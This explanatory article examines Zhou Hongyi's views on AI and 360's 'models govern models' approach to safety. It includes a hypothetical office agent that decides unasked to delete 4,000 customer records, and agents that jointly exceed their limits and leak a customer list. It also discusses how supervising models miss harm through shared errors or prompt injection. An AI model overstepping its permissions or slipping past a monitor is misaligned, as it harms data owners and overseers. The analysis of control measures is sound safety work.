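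Computing power was a harder problem than software. In the same week of February 2024, Zhou warned that it might become a barrier and suggested that all of China's AI companies pool theirs. By October 2026 he considered it the main obstacle. He proposed using American chips for training (building a model) as a stopgap, and Chinese chips for inference (running the finished model for users). *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (Ma, 2026) reports that inference computing was also one of three priorities in the plan he put forward as a political adviser in March 2026. The other two were agent platforms and AI security, both of which 360 sells.

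According to the June column in DoNews, Meta alone has more computing power than all of China's AI companies combined, and Chinese chips contribute only marginally to training. This fits Zhou's view of where the problem lies.

In December Zhou argued that China can offer a world-class AI service without waiting for its chips to equal those of the American chipmaker Nvidia. 凤凰网科技's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek与华为联手* (2026) reports his comments on figures that DeepSeek had published from running its models on Huawei chips. On some measures each chip managed only 30% to 40% of what a comparison Nvidia system did. Yet the typical wait for an answer to begin differed by just 72 milliseconds, and each Huawei card could bring in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices.

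He notes that 118 yuan is revenue, not profit. He also says that each card, counting reused work, handled over 35 times as much as it would have by computing everything afresh. DeepSeek's system found 97.2% of what it needed already stored from earlier requests, which left 2.8% to compute, and 1 divided by 0.028 is about 36. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from reusing stored work, which would help an Nvidia system too. The figures cover only inference, and they show that Chinese chips can serve a good model to many users. That is valuable, but the shortage that worries Zhou is worst in training.

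### Why he wants models to be open

Zhou's other answer to the gap is open source, by which he means models whose trained weights anyone may download, run and adapt. This put him at odds with Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, in April 2024. At a forum at Harvard, Zhou called the claim that open models are inferior to closed ones "nonsense", and Caixin's *In Depth* (2024) reports that many people took this as a reply to Li.

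Li had a serious case for closed models, which Liu (2024) sets out in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says*. Outsiders can read and improve the code of open software such as Linux, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. Meta invited contributions to its open model Llama but still did most of the development itself. The best models in both countries were closed. Closed models also earned money, and TechNode's *Open source models make little sense says Baidu CEO* (2024) quotes Li's view that only money attracts computing power and talent.

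Li was right about the best models of 2024, and his point about parameters still holds. But he also expected the lead of closed models to grow, which R1 contradicted within a year. Baidu has since let users download its own top models, according to Lee. Li's worry about money has proved more accurate. The AI-written article on 新浪网 cites Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese models cost a quarter to an eighth as much to run for agent work as leading foreign ones, but that some of their makers have operating margins of around minus 30% to minus 39%. Zhou sees the losses as necessary to gain scale first and set world prices later.

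By October 2026 he was saying open source was certain to win. He expects Chinese open models to spread from countries in the Belt and Road programme to American institutions that want to run AI on their own machines, then into companies, living rooms, robots and cars. When DeepSeek open-sourced its inference software that month, he told 澎湃新闻 (*周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源*, 2026) that the deeper issue was "sovereign AI", meaning that users control the AI they depend on. He said a company that rents its AI relies on a tap that someone else controls. If the supplier raises prices, the company has to pay, and if the supplier changes the service, the company's business may stop.

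This is a good argument for downloading a model, because no supplier can take it back. It is a weaker argument for the "sovereign AI operating system" from 360 that Zhou announced in the same conversation. Some government bodies and companies already use it. A customer who moves to it controls the model but may come to depend on 360 for much of the rest of the system.

Open models are also hard to reconcile with his warning that hacking skill can now be copied. If an open model has that skill, anyone can download it, and its maker can't recall it. Zhou mentions the American fear that open source resembles nuclear proliferation because it would let a petty villain launch serious attacks, but he treats it mainly as a talking point. It is fair to reply that defenders can download the same models, but attackers would still have them.

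Zhou told 钛媒体 that OpenAI and its rivals were behaving like a nuclear club rushing to sign a non-proliferation treaty. He thinks they raise fears about AI to hold back latecomers, and that alarm in Washington might also bring harsher sanctions on China and slow its open-source work. He joked that a company was now embarrassed to claim AGI unless its model had escaped control or hacked something. He offers no document to prove the companies' motive. He also noted that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump had both come out against the alarm.

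Some people in China go further and call AI safety a new "Star Wars", a trap to make the country waste effort or stop. Zhou finds this one-sided because he thinks the danger is real and that stories which sound far-fetched today could come true in two or three years.

### Who keeps their job?

Zhou doesn't believe companies will be able to replace all their staff with AI. At ISC in June 2026, he said that people still have to judge what agents produce and clean up after their mistakes (杨, 2026, *周鸿祎：AI不能完全取代人，AI出错后还是需要人去收拾烂摊子*). He expected people who can train and use agents to do well, and said the employees who lose out will be those who don't know how to use AI.

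This is sound career advice, but it leaves open how many jobs will remain. If one person with agents can do the work of five, and the company has no more work for the others, four people may lose their jobs even if all five are good with AI.

He was gloomier in September, when he responded to Musk's prediction that AI would be able to do all purely digital work by the end of 2027. 快科技's *周鸿祎谈马斯克最疯狂的预言* (2026) reports that he strongly agreed with a professor, 孙黎明, who feared that the new wealth would go to a few companies while ordinary people lost both their work and their sense of being useful. Zhou thought the problem was who owns the best AI, and said that if a few giants monopolise it, everyone else will only be able to watch.

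His remedy is again open source, which he admits won't solve everything. With an agent, one person can now research, write code and plan a project that used to need a team. That helps people who have something to build and can pay for the computing power. It does less for an employee whose wages depended on few people being able to do the work. The companies that own the data centres get paid whether the model is open or closed.

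## How does he propose to make AI safe, and does the remedy hold up?

Zhou proposes having security models and agents monitor and restrain other AI systems, under the slogan "using models to govern models" (以模治模). He proposed an early version at ISC in August 2023, in which a small model would screen ChatGPT's inputs and outputs. According to 环球网, he said the small model would only have to recognise a dangerous question or answer, and wouldn't need to be very capable or know anything about crime.

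That could work reasonably well for a chatbot. An agent can delete a file without producing any offensive text, so its supervisor has to check its actions too. By September 2026, Zhou was describing two lines of defence in 360 publicity that the financial site Caijing carried. The first is meant to keep the large model secure and its output reliable. The second covers an agent for as long as it is in use, so that people can audit its actions, intervene and block it.

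### An agent in the customer database

Suppose a sales manager asks an office agent to remove duplicates from the customer database, and the agent decides to delete 4,000 records. A system of the kind Zhou describes could deal with this as follows:

1. The agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the rest of the network. It can reach the customer database but not the payroll.
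2. The agent writes a request to delete the records. An ordinary program checks whether its account has permission to delete anything. If it doesn't, the request fails there.
3. If it does, a supervising model reads the manager's instruction, the proposed command and the log of what the agent has done so far. It notices that the command would delete every customer without an email address, which nobody asked for.
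4. The supervisor can allow the command, flag it, block it or hold it for a person. If the agent keeps trying other ways to delete the records, the supervisor can stop it and shut down the virtual machine.
5. The manager looks at the list, finds 300 real duplicates and approves only those.
6. The log keeps the request, the supervisor's decision and the manager's approval, so that someone can later work out what happened.

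In the October 2026 interview with 钛媒体, these supervisors appear as a team of "guards" for companies with thousands of agents.

The supervising model is useful because the same permission lets an agent delete a duplicate customer record or a genuine one, and telling them apart requires some understanding of what the manager wanted. But the model has to stop a wrong deletion before the database carries it out. Reading a log days later is little help in recovering the records unless there is also a backup.

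Zhou warned a public security forum in Lianyungang in September that agents can also spread errors to one another and overstep their limits together, according to Caijing. One agent might copy the customer list to a shared folder, and another might email the folder's contents to a supplier. Each may have permission for its own step, so a guard that watches only one of them could miss the leak.

### Who guards the guards?

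The main weakness is that the supervisor is itself a model. It can misunderstand the request or invent a reason to approve it, and prompt injection works on it too.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 changes the office agent proposes is harmful, and that the supervisor misses 5% of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are independent, one in every 20,000 proposed changes is harmful and gets through. But if both are built on the same model, whatever caused the agent's mistake may well cause the supervisor to miss it. If the supervisor then misses 80% of the harmful changes, the figure rises to one in 1,250, and the company has paid for a second model that stops only a fifth of them.

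A stricter supervisor raises more false alarms. If it wrongly stops 2% of harmless changes, and the company's agents make 10,000 changes a day, someone has to review about 200 false alarms daily and will probably start approving changes without reading them.

Zhou's partial answer is not to rely on the supervising model alone. At ISC in June 2026 he recommended isolating agents in virtual machines or a cloud "office" and strictly limiting their tools, according to 钛媒体. He compared this to not letting a new employee install an unknown program and use it to explore the company network. The small supervisor he proposed in 2023 is also useful because it has few abilities and can't do much damage itself, though it may be easier to fool. He doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes in either account, or give a figure for how often a supervisor misses something.

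A product that 360 abandoned may be the best evidence about the remedy. The company spent half a year on a "safe lobster", an attempt to stop an open-ended agent like OpenClaw from deleting files and damaging machines. It concluded that nobody could predict what such an agent would do next, and turned to a more manageable design modelled on Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Wang in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos*, the new design is an agent that follows a set workflow with approved tools. Cost also played a part in the decision. Zhou said open-ended agents can use tens of times, or even a hundred times, as much computing.

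360 restricted what the lobster agent could do. If models could reliably govern models, it could have left the agent unrestricted and had another model supervise it. The restrictions were sensible, but permission lists and virtual machines are ordinary security engineering and work without another AI watching. The October claim that only another group of AIs can fight an out-of-control AI therefore seems too strong. Isolation can also fail, as OpenAI found in July 2026, so there is still a good case for adding a supervising model as an extra layer.

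### From sorting alarms to a "Chinese Mythos"

Zhou's products also use AI to defend networks against human attackers. At the 2023 conference he said 360 was training a specialised model on its records of past attacks to judge whether an alarm was real. He said the model was over 96% or 97% accurate, compared with a little over 80% for a good human analyst, and he planned to use it once it passed 99%.

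Even 99% accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds, because most alarms are false. If one alarm in a thousand is a real attack, and the model is right 99% of the time about real and false alarms alike, it will flag about ten false alarms for every real attack. Someone would still have to check those eleven or so alarms, though that is far less work than checking all thousand.

By the 2024 conference this work had become the 360 Security Model, which 360 gave away to customers of its other products. China Daily lists its six sub-models, which cover attack detection, security operations, attack tracing, knowledge management, data protection and finding weaknesses in code. In March 2025 Zhou was promoting "using AI to secure AI", with security models protecting a company's large model, its agents and the internal documents they draw on. He explained in Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure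 AI’ in large language model applications* (2025) that a chatbot trained on confidential files may reveal them to someone who has no right to see them.

Zhou's June 2026 keynote, published in full in Sina's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), was mostly about Anthropic's Mythos. He argued that attack and defence had stayed roughly in balance for thirty years because serious flaws were hard to find, but that Mythos finds them a hundred times faster and at perhaps a thousandth of the cost. He said American organisations can use it to scan Chinese software, while Chinese companies have no access to it. He called this a second "one-way transparency", after the years when foreign hackers went undetected in Chinese networks.

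He then presented two tools named after a martial arts novel. Tulongfeng (图龙锋) looks for flaws in software. Yitianzhen (仪天阵) defends networks by sorting alarms, investigating them and responding automatically.

CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) describes how Tulongfeng works. A group of agents first picks out the parts of a program that an attacker is most likely to target, then follows data from file to file, looking for a place where it could do harm. When the agents find a possible flaw, they set up an isolated test environment, write an attack and try it. A successful attack is good evidence that the flaw is real, and this step is probably the best part of the design.

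Zhou admitted that Chinese models were 20% to 30% behind in basic ability, though he cited no test to support the estimate. He argued that good organisation makes up for the gap. America was training a genius hacker, he said, while 360 was assembling a professional team. He claimed that this approach gave Tulongfeng "Mythos-equivalent capabilities" and that only 360 had made it work, according to *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

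Microsoft had already described a very similar system, with more than 100 agents that find flaws, debate them and prove that an attacker could use them. This supports Zhou's view that a team of agents can do this work but contradicts his claim that only 360 had managed it.

Much less information is available about Yitianzhen. 360 announced it as released in June, while Wang wrote that the company still planned to release it. The publicity describes what it does but doesn't give figures for how many attacks it stopped or how often it blocked something harmless. Yitianzhen is the closer of the two to a guard, so those figures would be more useful than a count of software flaws.

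### What does a count of flaws prove?

360 has published a rapidly growing count of the flaws its AI has found. The April figure in the table is for an earlier system that 360 called a "Vulnerability Discovery Agent", and the other figures are for Tulongfeng.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws found, according to 360 | Officially confirmed, according to 360 |
|---|---|---|
| April | nearly 1,000 | not given |
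| 24 June | 3,432 | 105 |
| 2 September | over 10,000 | 212 |
| October | over 10,000 | not given |
| 4 November | over 15,000 | not given |

The June figures come from 360 and appear in Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业，“旧药方”失灵，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos应对新风险* (2026), which the site labels as company publicity and asks readers to check for themselves. Reuters reported the same numbers but said it could not verify them, so its report doesn't independently confirm them. The details also changed between reports. Caijing says regulators confirmed 105 flaws, several of which the national database rated high-risk, while CBINEWS says all 105 were confirmed as high-risk.

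In June, officials had confirmed about 3% of the flaws. By September the total had grown by more than 6,500 and the confirmed number by 107, which is under 2% of the increase. Outsiders have therefore confirmed at most a few hundred of the ten thousand flaws. The rest may still be real, since confirmation takes time and 360 may not have submitted them all.

A minor bug in an obscure program also counts as much as a hole in Windows. The total doesn't show how many of the flaws were new, how many the makers have fixed, or how many the system missed. Zhou's individual examples are more convincing. He said Tulongfeng had found a flaw in Windows that had gone unnoticed for five years, one in Office for eight and one in Excel for ten, and that Microsoft had acknowledged all three. If so, the tool can find serious flaws in software that many experts have examined.

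Microsoft's own tests are more informative than a count of flaws because the number of flaws was known in advance. Its system found all 21 flaws testers had planted in a program, with no false alarms, and 96% of the cases confirmed over five years in one part of Windows. It also scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public test built from 1,507 real flaws. Xu (2026) reports in *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* that Tulongfeng had reached 99.4% on the same test by November and taken first place.

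That is a very good score, and better evidence of 360's skill than the 15,000 figure. But CyberGym mainly measures whether a system can reproduce a known flaw from a description, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

None of these results tests the remedy for loss of control. Finding a flaw in Excel makes Excel safer once Microsoft fixes it, and the fix may close a hole that a runaway agent could have used. It doesn't show that a supervising model would notice an office agent about to delete the wrong customer records. A fair test would give the supervising model thousands of agent actions, some harmful, and report how many harmful ones it missed and how many harmless ones it stopped. 360 already does this kind of counting for software flaws, so it should be able to do it for supervising models.

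### What the critics say

It-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning* reports that Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies Chinese cybersecurity, examined 360's earlier claims for the Natto Thoughts blog in April 2026. 360 had said that its AI contributed to finding about half of the flaws the company identified at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest that it won, according to SecurityWeek. "Contributed" could mean anything from flagging a suspicious file to doing all the work.

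OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that experts thought 360's system sped up separate stages of the research but did not match the reasoning claimed for Mythos. Others dispute some of the flaws 360 claimed to have found, or credit them to different researchers. 360 did not immediately respond to Insurance Journal's (2026) request for comment. The criticism predates Tulongfeng, which may be better, but 360's claims would be more credible if it had responded.

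Other critics object to Zhou's sales pitch. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) notes that Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and then offered his own company's solution. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* compares his language to that of the Cold War.

The nuclear comparison is weak because a country can display a missile without losing it, but once it reveals a software flaw, the other side can fix it. Zhou partly anticipates this objection by saying that the deterrent is the ability to keep finding flaws rather than any single flaw. He also says openly that such tools are useful for attack, which will not reassure foreign readers.

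Gartner analysts Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026) warn in *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品,引发在华企业非对称AI风险* that 360 has opened Tulongfeng only to an elite group of Chinese partners, so other companies in China face a "double exclusion". The partners belong to an alliance that 360 launched with about 20 Chinese makers of chips, servers, operating systems and databases. Zhou has promised to search critical infrastructure for flaws for free, much as 360 once gave away antivirus software.

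In June he said that China must have its own Mythos, but that only authorised business customers should use it, because unlimited access would let ordinary people carry out cyberattacks. This policy is reasonable, but it is very close to the one he accuses American labs of adopting to protect their lead, and it fits poorly with his confidence in open models.

### What he asks the government for

As a CPPCC member, Zhou has made similar requests three years running, and 360 would qualify for most of the support he seeks. In 2024 he asked for support for specialised models in industry, and for companies with experience in both security and AI to work on the safety of large models. In 2025 he asked for policies to support leading companies that offer "security plus AI". His 2026 proposals again included AI security.

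His requests often resemble what the government was already doing. For example, it announced "AI Plus", a programme to promote AI across the economy, at the same March 2024 session where he made that year's proposals, so those proposals came too late to inspire it. He may have had influence in private, but there is no good evidence that he caused any particular policy.

Zhou favors milder regulation than his warnings might suggest. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering a chatbot to the public. Zhou hasn't campaigned against these requirements. The tolerance he asked for in 2025 would apply after a chatbot is approved, giving companies time to correct errors before regulators penalize them. He thought this would help more companies do what DeepSeek had done.

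That would help small developers, who can least afford a fine over one strange answer. It would be more convincing if it covered only what chatbots say, since a company can't easily undo a payment made by an agent or the leak of a customer list.

He also wants ordinary people to understand AI better, and gave free online lectures about it in early 2024. In the October interview, he advised companies to train all staff first, then give them personal tools kept away from core production systems. After three to six months, they can start on agents built around their workflows. At 360, he encouraged employees to use AI as much as they liked, even to write web novels, until it became a habit. Now he expects results for every 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers measure use.

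This helps sell AI, but it also makes the safeguards work better. The manager in the database example is useful only if she understands what she is approving. Zhou pointed out in June that many break-ins need no software flaw, because attackers guess a weak password or trick an employee, and training is one of the few defences against that.

### The children's smartwatch

360 had an embarrassing failure of its own in August 2024. A parent filmed a 360 children's smartwatch being asked whether Chinese people are the smartest in the world, and the video spread quickly. The watch's answer insulted Chinese people's faces and intelligence and denied China's famous inventions.

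Zhou apologised on Weibo. He explained that the watch was an old version from May 2022 and didn't use a large model. It had taken its answer from a public website. He said 360 had removed the harmful material and was upgrading the software to an AI version.

If that is right, no large model went wrong here, and the incident is evidence about 360's controls rather than the quality of 360 Zhinao. The watch read unchecked text from the internet to a child, more than two years after that version came out. A year earlier, Zhou had proposed at ISC that a small model check answers before anyone sees them. Such a check would have suited this product well, and the insults were crude enough that even a simple filter should have caught them.

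The promised upgrade would not have fixed the problem by itself either, because a large model can also produce an offensive answer. The new watch would therefore need the same check as the old one.
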